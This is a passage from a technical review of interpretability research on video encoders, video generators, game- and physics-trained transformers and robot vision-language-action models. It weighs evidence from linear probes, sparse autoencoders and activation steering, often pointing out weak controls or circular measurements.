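Joseph and colleagues then tried to change the direction that V-JEPA 2 Large represents. Editing only the ring of MLP units had little effect, so they used the weights from the repeated probes instead. They changed the part of the activation in the probes' subspace so that every probe would give the target angle. The average error remained above 80 degrees when they used a single probe, but fell below 0.5 degrees when they used all of the probes at layer 8.

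The paper's appendix describes a stricter test. The researchers built the edits from 240 clips, applied them to 103 others and measured the result with a separate probe trained only on those 103. Without an edit, this probe's readings were on average 82.9 degrees from the target, which was always 90 degrees. Edits using one to five probes left the error above 50 degrees, while edits using 20 reduced it to 11.9 degrees. Even on unedited clips, the separate probe missed the true direction by 4.9 degrees. The error of less than 0.5 degrees was therefore almost certainly measured with the same probes used to build the edit.

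In both tests, an edit succeeds if a decoder gives the intended answer. The decoder reads the same layer that the researchers edited, so the tests don't involve the rest of the network or change how any deployed system behaves. Refusal steering, by contrast, changes what a chat model does. Joseph and colleagues contrast the two cases as high-dimensional and low-dimensional steering, but the outcomes are too different to compare directly.

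The two studies also used different vectors. The refusal direction is the difference between two average activations, while the video study used probe weights. A difference of averages would probably have worked on the video study's own measure. If a linear probe's output is, on average, "left" for clips of leftward motion and "up" for clips of upward motion, then adding the average "up" activation and subtracting the average "left" one must move the output from left to up, because a linear probe responds to each added vector separately. One vector would be enough for that pair of directions. The need for dozens of dimensions may therefore come from steering with probe weights, not from how the model represents motion. A separate and more important question is whether either kind of edit would change what V-JEPA 2 predicts will happen next.

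### Can one vector control plausibility?

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports successful steering with a single vector in VideoMAE-base, an older and smaller encoder with twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. Alam trained a linear probe for plausibility at layer 5 on IntPhys clips and scaled its weight vector to length 1 to get a "concept activation vector". Adding 5 times this vector to every token raised the average probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1.0 on 72 test clips. Subtracting the same amount lowered it to about 0.

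However, the probability comes from the probe that supplied the vector. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of the tokens, b is the probe's constant term and α is the strength of the edit, the probe's score after steering is

$$w\cdot\left(\bar{x}+\alpha\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)+b=(w\cdot\bar{x}+b)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

The edit always adds α‖w‖ to the score, so a large enough α will push any clip to either answer. The same would happen with a probe trained on random labels.

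Adding the vector at layers 6 to 11 could not have changed the probe's reading, because the probe reads layer 5, which the model computes before those layers. The lack of change therefore does not support Alam's further conclusion that the effect is localized. Adding the vector at layers 0 to 4 did change the reading. The formula does not guarantee this, but the change mainly shows that part of the added vector is still in the residual stream at layer 5.

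VideoMAE-base does not show the jump found in V-JEPA 2 either. Its probes were right 69.8 percent of the time at layer 0 and 70.1 percent at layer 5. This fits the finding that the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models had no reliable transition.

The two steering studies therefore don't conflict. Alam steered a yes-or-no judgment and measured the result with the same probe used to make the edit. Joseph and colleagues steered an angle in a different model and, in their stricter test, measured the result with a separate probe. Their single-probe edits would also have succeeded by construction if they had measured each one with its own probe. Alam's vector might likewise fail when measured with a separate probe.

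The results also don't clearly conflict on how many dimensions encode plausibility. Alam's repeated probes fell to near chance after two or three rounds, compared with about 20 for V-JEPA 2. But Alam's probes started much closer to chance, at 70 percent accuracy rather than near 90 percent, so we would expect them to need fewer rounds even if both models represented plausibility in the same way.

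### Does a stronger probe read the answer or compute it?

All of these studies rely heavily on linear probes, which may miss information that a model stores less directly. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli et al., 2026) compared three kinds of probe across models with different training methods. The linear probe and a small MLP both received the average of all tokens, while a temporal attentive probe received every token separately and combined them with its own attention layers.

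The main test used Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark that pairs similar-looking videos with opposite answers. The researchers kept 4,943 pairs in which one video is physically plausible and the other is not. A pair counts only if the probe is right about both videos, so guessing independently on each video would succeed for 25 percent of pairs. The table gives the results for each model's best layer.

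| Model | Training | Linear | MLP | Temporal attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Predicts vectors | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicts vectors | 47.9% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Predicts vectors | 43.2% | 71.9% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | Fills in pixels | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Fills in pixels | 36.0% | 66.4% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | Generates video | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% |

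For the V-JEPA family, pair consistency rises from 43–48 percent with linear probes to 92.5–95 percent with attentive probes, reported in the paper's text as above 93 percent. It is unclear how much of this increase comes from information in the encoder's representations and how much from computation by the attentive probe, a small transformer trained on 2,965 pairs. If the encoder supplied only the ball's position at each moment, the probe could still learn to compare positions and detect a jump.

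An MLP probe gets only one averaged vector, so it cannot compare tokens, yet it reaches 72 to 88 percent for the V-JEPA models. Most of the information it needs must therefore already be in the average, though the probe may still have to combine several pieces of it. For the two VideoMAE models, the attentive probe scores about 25 points higher than the MLP probe, so its comparisons between tokens may matter more there.

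Differences between layers are further evidence that the encoder computes some of the information needed to judge plausibility. With MLP probes on V-JEPA 2, pair consistency rose from 51.6 percent a quarter of the way through the network to 86.3 percent at the end. However, when Joseph and colleagues trained a new V-JEPA predictor on the output of each encoder layer, it judged plausibility surprisingly well even from layer 0, where linear probes are near chance. They suggest that the predictor learned to compute the missing information itself. A sufficiently powerful probe could do the same.

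Punzo and colleagues also retrained the attentive probes with the labels shuffled within each pair, and pair consistency fell to between 9 and 17 percent. This confirms that the original scores depended on the true labels. It can't establish whether the probes read the answer from the encoder's features or computed it themselves, because even a powerful probe can't predict random labels for new videos. Training the same attentive probe on the features of an untrained encoder would be more informative.

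Another control shuffled the frames of each clip. V-JEPA's attentive probe still got both videos right in about 72 percent of pairs, compared with about 11 percent when given a single frame repeated. The probe evidently needs several frames, but often not in the right order. So even when a probe can read an answer from the encoder, that answer may rest on something simpler than how objects move.

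V-JEPA's advantage did not appear on IntPhys2. Each IntPhys2 scene has four clips, and the probe has to rank both possible clips above both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. With attentive probes, the original VideoMAE scored highest at 73.9 percent, compared with 66.0 percent for V-JEPA 2. The test had only 51 scenes and scores varied considerably between training runs, so these results do not establish that either training method is better.

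### What the model's own predictions show

Researchers can test V-JEPA 2's predictions without a probe. Its predictor estimates the vectors for later parts of a clip, and the prediction error is the difference between these estimates and the actual vectors. Researchers often treat a high error as a sign of surprise at an impossible event.

Hristov and colleagues tested this with clips of a ball falling above either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball stopped at the height of the platform in some clips and kept falling in others. If the error measured physical surprise, it should be higher when the ball fell through the platform than when it stopped there, and higher when the ball stopped in midair at the opening than when it fell through. The error was higher on average for stopping in both settings, so it followed the ball's path rather than whether that path was possible.

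The researchers also chose an error threshold on separate clips and used it to flag impossible events. Its accuracy was 80.7 percent over the opening and 27.1 percent on the platform, an average of 53.9 percent. It wrongly flagged about 69 percent of the possible clips, including every clip in which the ball came to rest on the platform. The experiment covers only one kind of event, but it shows that prediction error can be a poor guide to plausibility even in a model family where probing the middle layers works much better.

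## What is found inside models that generate video or simulate games?

A video generator or game simulator produces what happens next and then continues from its own output, whereas a video encoder such as V-JEPA 2 takes in an existing clip. Causal tests are therefore easier in principle, because a researcher can edit the model's internal state and check whether the video or game changes to match. The clearest results of this kind come from small transformers trained on game moves, while the evidence from large video generators comes mostly from probes.

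It is also less obvious which activations to read. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) divides video-generating world models into two main classes. Autoregressive models produce a video piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, running the whole network at each step. A diffusion model with 30 layers that takes 100 steps computes 3,000 vectors for a single patch.

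Researchers have trained SAEs on image diffusion models in several ways. According to *SharedSAE* (2026), early work trained a separate SAE for each place in the network, and later methods trained one SAE for a single block across all denoising steps. SharedSAE uses one SAE for several blocks and all steps. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) point out that activations at neighboring steps are largely predictable from each other. Their SAE therefore takes as input the first activation and the error of a linear prediction at each later step.

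### A board inside a list of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip enemy discs by enclosing them. The model never received a board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, 0.01 percent of its top predictions were illegal moves, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02 percent when the training games left out one of the four possible opening moves.

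Linear probes got at least 20 percent of the board's squares wrong, not much better than the error of about 27 percent for an untrained model. A small MLP probe reduced the error to 1.7 percent. To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the MLP probe predicted a different disc on one square. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors, down from 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

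*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes could read the board when discs were labeled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The board had seemed to be encoded nonlinearly because earlier linear probes were trained to predict whether discs were black or white. Adding a vector to the residual stream was enough to edit the model's representation of the board.

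A linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let p be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when the product mp is +1, and no weighted sum of m and p gives their product. A linear probe for black and white will therefore fail on a model that stores m along a direction.

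### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

In Sudoku, each digit must appear exactly once in every row, column and three-by-three box. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, where each token represents a digit placed in a particular cell. The model solved 97.5 percent of new puzzles.

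Linear probes identified the digit in a given cell only about 80 percent of the time. In the middle layers, they determined with perfect accuracy whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box, and which digits were still possible for an empty cell. Let r, c and b be 1 if a digit already appears in the cell's row, column and box respectively, and 0 otherwise. The digit is possible only when r + c + b = 0, which a linear probe can test. The digit in a filled cell is not given by a simple sum of this kind.

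The probes' directions fit this explanation closely. Suppose the direction for "3 is possible here" is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box. Two cells that share only a row should have a similarity of 1/3, and two that share a row and a box should have 2/3. The measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65, and the similarity was close to 0 for cells that shared nothing.

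Kniazev and Fijalkow then edited the row, column and box directions as if the model's next placement had already happened. At layer 4, the logit for that placement fell from 16.8 to about −8, and the top prediction almost always changed. The same edit also changed the top prediction 98.7 percent of the time at the earliest point tested, even though the probes found no stable code before layer 4. The paper reports no comparison with random directions, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the model's computation in general.

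The evidence for single neurons is stronger. In the last MLP, 91 neurons each respond when exactly one digit remains possible for a particular cell. Each of the 81 cells has one or two of these neurons. When only one digit is possible, the logit lens applied just before this MLP ranks the correct digit first among the cell's nine options 98.77 percent of the time. The neuron then raises all nine options about equally, so it selects the cell but not the digit.

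To test this, the researchers used 1,000 boards with two such cells and switched off the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The probability of the correct placement fell by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell's placement rose slightly. This is level-three evidence that the neurons do what their activations suggest. Apart from its vocabulary, the model works like a language model, so the result extends the language findings to a new subject but not to a new kind of input.

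### When a readable state can also be edited

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested whether a small set of discrete rules makes these codes so clean. They trained transformers with the same eight-layer design on several environments. Some were simplified versions of Othello. In one, players could place a disc next to any of their own, and in others, discs never flipped. Another environment, Rayworld, has two discs that drift across a flat area at constant velocity. Each frame is a row of up to 128 brightness values, seen from a single point.

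The researchers changed one disc's color in Othello or position in Rayworld, both in the real simulator and in the model's activations. They scored the model's next prediction with

$$\text{Edit Index}=\frac{d_{\mathrm{old}}-d_{\mathrm{new}}}{d_{\mathrm{old}}+d_{\mathrm{new}}}$$

where $d_{\mathrm{new}}$ is its distance from the simulator's output after the edit and $d_{\mathrm{old}}$ is its distance from the output without the edit. The distances cover only the parts of the output that should change. A perfect edit scores +1, and Brodjian and colleagues require at least +0.4 for success, along with a lower error over the whole output.

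The two main editing methods compared were linear steering and an inverse map. Linear steering makes the smallest change to the model's activations that makes a linear probe output the target value. An inverse map is a small network trained to produce a whole activation vector from the simulator's state. This vector then replaces the model's own at one layer.

| Environment | Linear probe score (1 is perfect) | Linear steering | Inverse map |
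|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Othello, simpler placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 values per frame | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

Discrete rules don't guarantee that edits will work. In the version of Othello with standard placement and no flipping, the probe was perfectly accurate but every edit failed. Discs in that game always fill the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its color, and the model doesn't have to represent color separately. A probe can read the color even from an untrained model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear representation of the board in a one-layer Othello model, and Brodjian and colleagues cite it as evidence that edits can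 fail in shallow models even when the board is easy to read.

Their explanation uses the causal state, which is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does. Standard Othello probably has few shortcuts that are simpler than tracking the board. In Rayworld, the model can predict the next frame by shifting the recent frames and refining the result, without working out where the discs are in two dimensions. The inverse map seems to succeed there by writing a partly finished picture of the next frame. Sudoku also fits this explanation, since rows, columns and boxes are exactly what determine whether a placement is legal.

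A further experiment supports the explanation. The researchers changed the viewpoint from frame to frame and had the model form its internal state before it received the next viewpoint, so a shifted picture was no longer enough. With eight values per frame, linear steering improved from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the model had access to the whole history while drawing the frame.

These scores cover only the next step. To make an edit persist as the model continued, Brodjian and colleagues also had to rewrite the model's history. Their models have only about 25 million parameters, far fewer than modern video generators.

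### Physical information in video generators

Esmati and colleagues examined three such generators: WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. All three are diffusion models that work on a compressed version of the video. At each step, the network outputs a velocity v, which moves the compressed video Z from noise at t = 0 toward a finished clip at t = 1. To find the states that correspond to an existing clip, the researchers ran this process backward:

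$$Z_{t-\Delta}=Z_t-\Delta\,v(Z_t,t)$$

They then trained linear probes to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. Halfway through the process, probes on WAN were right for 81.27 percent of clips, averaged over its layers and two benchmarks, compared with 71.36 percent for probes on V-JEPA 2 Large. This doesn't establish that WAN represents physics better, because the average includes V-JEPA 2's early layers, where plausibility is barely readable. But probes on the compressed videos alone did no better than guessing, so the information must become readable through WAN's computation. Plausibility was most readable from the middle of the network onward, as in the video encoders.

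Probes could also recover the starting position and speed of a thrown ball, with an R² of at least 0.88 in every model. The plausibility probe worked better when the backward process was more accurate. For WAN, it was right about 82 percent of the time with 100 steps and 57 percent with 20, even though the states from the 20-step version could still reproduce the original video with only mild loss of quality.

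Esmati and colleagues describe these models as containing physical information that their videos do not show. However, the probes were tested on benchmark clips, not on the generators' own mistakes, so the results show only that the network responds differently to possible and impossible clips when it processes them. To support the stronger description, a study would have to find cases where a generator produces an impossible event while a probe correctly classifies it as impossible.

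The researchers also added random noise to one layer at a time while the models generated videos, then used the probes to measure how implausible the results were. Noise in WAN's early layers had the largest effect, although the probes worked best on layer 22. LTX was sensitive to noise in both early and late layers. Early noise passes through more of the network and may damage the picture in many ways, so this test cannot isolate physical information. Level-three evidence would require an edit that produces a particular physical change, such as making a ball bounce higher.

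Other studies look for attention heads that follow motion. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) finds that some heads track moving objects across frames while others follow the layout of a single frame. A head can also score highly in this kind of search because of position rather than motion. In *Training-free steering of video diffusion models for functional object interaction* (2026), some of the highest-scoring "motion" heads pointed the same way in every scene, so the researchers discarded them before choosing ten to use. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) followed nine training runs and found that only a minority of the heads that link frames became specialized.

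An edit can also improve a video without controlling any concept. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, studied massive activations, which are rare, extremely large values in a few fixed dimensions. Enlarging these values weakens the updates that attention and MLP layers make to a token. Adjusting them early in generation made videos more coherent, but the adjustment affects the size of these updates more than it affects a specific concept such as motion.

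### Simulations of fluids

Walrus is a large model trained to simulate continuous physical systems such as fluids. *Physics Steering* (2025) used the method behind refusal steering on Walrus, computing directions for physical concepts and adding them to the model's activations during a simulation to change the outcome. Breaking those activations into features has been harder. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) trained an SAE with more than 20,000 features on Walrus and tested it on a simple flow in which layers of fluid slide past one another.

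About 10 percent of the features correlated significantly with enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid swirls, leaving some 2,000 candidates for this one quantity. Even the top-ranked features had no stable match with familiar physical quantities. Walrus still reproduced the flow reasonably well, so accurate simulation apparently does not require features that match standard physical variables, or at least not features that this SAE could find.

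### World models that take actions as input

World models are most relevant to robots when they predict the results of actions, because a robot can then use them to plan. Dreamer, Genie, Cosmos and V-JEPA 2-AC are prominent models or model families of this kind. A limited search found no study that edited the internal state of any of them and measured a change in plans. The available evidence comes from smaller models, or from studies that changed the actions instead of the activations.

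*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied two models that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS predicts image tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND uses diffusion. Linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND. But the part of IRIS that turns images into tokens already reached 0.83, so the transformer added almost nothing to this score.

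The untrained-model baseline is also suspiciously weak. Its probes had an R² of about −1.2, far worse than always guessing the average, which suggests that they overfitted. With better-tuned probes, Kutluozen and colleagues could read positions fairly well from an untrained image model.

Zhang also shifted the activations of IRIS along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation above 0.95, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses these directions. But a large enough shift in almost any direction could change the predictions, and the study reports no comparison with random directions. It also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place.

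Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran a much stricter test on a much simpler model. The model simulates two colliding discs and receives their positions and velocities as numbers. It stores its state in 192 numbers, which it updates at every step. For 1,024 examples, Liu and Chen compared this state before and after a change in one disc's velocity and found the few directions that accounted for most of the differences. They then used a linear formula to calculate how far to move the state along each direction for a requested change in velocity.

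After a single edit to its state, the model continued for 12 steps without further input. Editing the state along four directions was enough to make the model follow the path that the real simulator produced after the same change, but one or two directions were not enough. Random edits of equal size failed. Two of three newly trained models passed all the main tests, and the third fell short only in runs without collisions. Edits to a disc's position did not pass the controls.

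This is level-three evidence that a small edit can change a predicted future, not only the next output. The number four also matches the number of velocity values in this world, as we would expect if each value had roughly its own direction. However, the edited models had trained on examples with sudden velocity changes, which may have made them easier to steer than a model trained only on ordinary motion.

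*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that a model can represent the present well and still predict the effects of actions badly. The main test used Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and three versions of LeWorldModel, which learns from video. Probes could read the robot's current speed with an R² of about 0.6. Vakalis then applied the same actions in the real simulator and in the model, and compared their effects on speed five steps later. The model's predicted effects had an R² between −6.3 and −3.4, much worse than predicting no effect.

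A general comparison of activations would have missed the problem because the predicted and real changes in the models' features were closely aligned overall, with similarities of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the predicted change that determined speed had almost no relation to the real effect and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

The severity varied across tasks and models. On Cheetah, the probes could read even the real effects only weakly, with an R² of 0.13 to 0.20. On a second task, where the real effects were much easier to read, one of three LeWorldModel versions was less accurate than always predicting no effect. Five versions of another model, PreJEPA, predicted effects close to zero on Cheetah. In every version that passed the initial checks, readings from the predicted outcome were less accurate than readings from the real one. A planner chooses between actions by comparing their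 predicted effects, so a probe that reads the robot's current speed well doesn't guarantee a sound plan.

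## Can internal features steer a robot?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot, so researchers can edit the model's activations and watch how the robot moves. They have made robots move lower, hover over objects and grasp a mug by its handle. Most of these edits control simple properties or stages of a movement. There is much weaker evidence that researchers can steer a robot through concepts such as color.

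### How a VLA produces movement

OpenVLA, a public model with 7 billion parameters, encodes the camera image with DINOv2 and SigLIP, then processes the result with the language model Llama 2. It outputs each small movement as seven tokens: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Each token has 256 possible values.

Other VLAs output continuous numbers. The simplest method is regression, in which a network predicts the movement in one step. Regression tends to average conflicting examples, so if half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the predicted path may run straight into it. Diffusion and flow matching avoid this by refining random noise into a single movement. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, uses flow matching. Its action expert refines noise ten times to produce a plan for the next 50 time steps. The robot may carry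 out only the first few steps of the plan before the model plans again with new images.

Language-model findings are most likely to hold in the backbone, the vision-language model inside a VLA. In OpenVLA, the backbone also produces the robot's movements, using the same output head that originally produced words. Some rarely used tokens now represent movements, and the rest of the vocabulary remains in place.

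The action expert in π0.5 is a smaller transformer that does not output words. At each layer, it attends to what the matching layer of the backbone has stored about the images and the instruction. It never receives the output of the backbone's last layer, so an edit there can't affect the robot. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* by adding randomly chosen SAE directions at different depths. Edits to the early layers of the action expert moved the gripper most, edits to the backbone moved it less, and edits after the last backbone layer did not move it.

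### Neurons that correspond to words

The first attempt to steer a VLA this way came from Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their method uses the fact, noted earlier, that each MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron i on input x, and $w_i$ is the neuron's vector. Applying the output head to $w_i$ gives the tokens whose scores the neuron raises most. This is the logit lens applied to a neuron's weights, so it needs no images or robot data.

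Häon and colleagues sampled ten neurons from every layer of π0, an earlier model in the same family as π0.5, and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0 was built from. They counted a neuron as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common. For example, the top tokens of one neuron in layer 15 of π0 included "strong", "tough" and "strength". Such patterns were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, so robot training apparently left much of this structure intact. Movement tokens appeared among the top tokens in every layer but were most common in the last. The researchers did not count patterns in random vectors, so it is unclear how many would arise by chance.

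To steer the robot, the researchers grouped neurons with related top tokens, such as "fast" or "up", either by hand or with a clustering algorithm. They then clamped the neurons in a group S, which means holding their activations at a fixed value α whatever the input:

$$\tilde a_i(x)=\begin{cases}\alpha & i\in S\\ a_i(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In tests of OpenVLA on ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm handles objects on a table, clamping "fast" neurons made the gripper move 27.73 percent farther on average than clamping "slow" ones. The effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so in at least one setting the difference was close to zero. The tests compared the two edits only with each other, so they don't show that either works better than clamping random neurons.

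In a second simulated test, "up" neurons from all layers moved the gripper by 0.098 on average, compared with 0.086 for neurons from the later half of the network and 0.007 for the earlier half. The researchers measured this movement along the y-axis, but other work on LIBERO uses z for vertical movement, so the test may not have measured height.

The tests on a real UR5 arm had better controls. The researchers fine-tuned π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movement tokens, on 75 demonstrations of placing a toy penguin in a basket. The arm carried the toy low in a third of the demonstrations, at medium height in another third and high in the rest, all with the same instruction. Clamping six "low" neurons at 10 produced the lowest paths over ten rollouts. Clamping six random neurons made little difference, and adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. This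 is level-three evidence for height, although it relies on a single group of random neurons. The comparison with prompting was also weak, because "low place penguin in basket" is an odd phrase that the fine-tuning data did not include.

"High" neurons barely changed the path. The pattern for speed was similar, with "slow" neurons reducing it and "fast" neurons having little effect. But in the speed test, the robot made only the unsteered movements, while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done at each step. The test therefore shows that steering changes the next planned movement, but not whether the robot can finish a task slowly. The paper gives no success rates for any of these experiments, so we don't know how often steering makes tasks fail.

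### Moving a reading into a target range

Clamping applies the same push whether or not the robot needs it. A probe can make the edit depend on the current activation, as long as the relevant variable is readable. According to Swann and colleagues, earlier probes could read variables such as object positions from most layers of OpenVLA with more than 90 percent accuracy. They also describe *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether probes could recover how the state changes from one moment to the next. Even a perfect score on that test would not prove that OpenVLA has a world model, because the model outputs the next movement, which largely determines how the arm's state changes.

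*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) trained linear probes on the backbones of four VLAs. The probes predicted the gripper's position with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00. High scores are unsurprising for most of these models because they receive measurements of the robot's own state as input, but OpenVLA doesn't receive them and still scored in this range. The probes predicted planned movements less accurately than the current state, especially in models trained on real-world data.

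The researchers then used the probes for steering. Let x be the average of a layer's token vectors and let $r = w\cdot x+b$ be the probe's reading. To bring the reading into the range from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$, they add the smallest vector u that will do so:

$$u=\begin{cases}(r_{\max}-r)\,w/\lVert w\rVert_2^2 & \text{if } r>r_{\max}\\ (r_{\min}-r)\,w/\lVert w\rVert_2^2 & \text{if } r<r_{\min}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

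Suppose the activation is a single number, the probe doubles it to predict height in centimeters (w = 2, b = 0), and the limit is 10 centimeters. An activation of 7 gives a reading of 14, so the correction is (10 − 14) × 2/4 = −2. The activation becomes 5 and the reading becomes 10. An activation of 4 gives a reading of 8, which is within the limit, so the method does not change the activation.

The correction guarantees that the new reading is in range, just as Alam's edits to a video encoder always changed the reading of the probe that supplied them, so the method has to be judged by what the arm does. Buurmeijer and colleagues ran π0.5 on LIBERO tasks and required it to lift objects either no more than 10 centimeters or at least 20. Over 100 rollouts per method, the correction greatly increased how often the robot kept to each limit, and task success remained high. Changing the prompt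 had little effect. Clamping neurons, as Häon and colleagues did, met the 10-centimeter maximum in about 74 percent of rollouts but never met the 20-centimeter minimum.

Two alternatives left the model's internals unchanged. The first, sampling up to 100 plans and choosing one that met the limit, succeeded less than 10 percent of the time and made the model nearly seven times slower. The internal correction added about 1 percent to its running time. The second alternative, changing the commanded movement directly, also worked well, but it needed a 4-centimeter safety margin for the lower limit. For height, a few lines of ordinary control code can therefore do what the internal edit does. The study reports no comparison with random directions, so the result does not reach level three.

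### Features from sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which finds only the variable the researcher chose in advance, an SAE can suggest variables nobody thought to look for. A person still has to work out what they are. Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA, averaging over tokens to get one vector per moment. They matched 95 of 120 randomly chosen features to a recognizable event or visual state.

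Most features seemed specific to a few training demonstrations. Swann and colleagues call a feature "general" if it responds to the same kind of event in many different episodes, usually in short bursts, and "memorized" if it stays active through one episode or a few similar scenes. They labeled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. For LIBERO, it estimates the probability that a feature is general as

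$$P=\sigma(-4.20+1.89\,o+1.80\,c+0.52\,a-0.36\,\ell)$$

where σ converts the sum into a probability, o is the average number of bursts per active episode, c is the share of episodes in which the feature is active, a is its typical peak and ℓ is the length of a burst as a share of the episode.

| Model and data | Features | General | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
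| π0.5 backbone, DROID (varied real-world scenes) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, ten LIBERO tasks | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

These shares of memorized features are probably too high. A feature that is active exactly once in every episode has o = 1 and c = 1, which gives a probability of only about 0.38 unless its peak is unusually strong. One feature in the LIBERO model responds to the arm's starting position and is active in 73 percent of episodes, yet the classifier labels it memorized. The difference between the two π0.5 models is more informative than the absolute numbers and suggests that training on more varied data produces more general features, although the researchers fitted a separate classifier for each dataset.

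Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 with two general features, testing each on three tasks. The first is normally active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. Adding its direction throughout a rollout made the robot move to the object and hover there without picking it up. The second is active while the robot carries something to its destination. Adding its direction made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. Both effects match the features' labels, but both made the task fail. The researchers describe these effects from trajectories and videos. They report no success rates and no matched test of whether random directions cause hovering. They also note that many features with clear labels had weak or unpredictable effects.

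*Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, by Khan, Boskov and colleagues, also reports steering a policy's discrete actions with a small number of SAE features. Swann and colleagues point out that this study did not examine whether the features were interpretable, and that its edits could change many features at once. The study is therefore stronger evidence that SAE directions can control a policy than that they describe what the policy represents.

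Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, measured effects on task success more thoroughly. They found the moments when the gripper's path changes, such as the start of a grasp, and grouped similar moments into events. They then ranked SAE features by how sharply they rise, fall or peak at these events. To test a feature, they multiplied its strength by a factor α and added only the resulting change to the original activation, because replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction could make the policy fail. In OpenVLA, this replacement cut success from 68 percent to nearly zero at three of the four layers tested, even though the reconstructions explained at least 91 percent of the variance.

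The table gives success rates on LIBERO after the researchers switched off one feature at a time (α = 0). The ranges cover four layers.

| Part of the policy | No edit | Top event features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, event features clearly matter more than random ones. The near-total failure of the action expert is harder to interpret, because switching off features with high average activation did just as much damage, whether or not they changed at events. Switching off a very active feature also changes the model's activations more than switching off a weakly active one.

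Jin and colleagues therefore compared edits of the same size. Reducing an event feature in the last layer of π0.5's action expert to 60 percent of its strength lowered success from 99 to 77 percent. Editing along a principal component, one of the directions in which the activations vary most, lowered it to 79.5 percent, and editing along a random direction lowered it to 89 percent. Most of the drop could thus be produced without an SAE. In OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a measurable effect.

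The features also affected tasks other than the ones they were chosen from. When the researchers chose a feature from an event in one task and switched it off, OpenVLA's success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points on that task and by 17.3 on a different one. Jin and colleagues suggest that many of these features contribute to movements that tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

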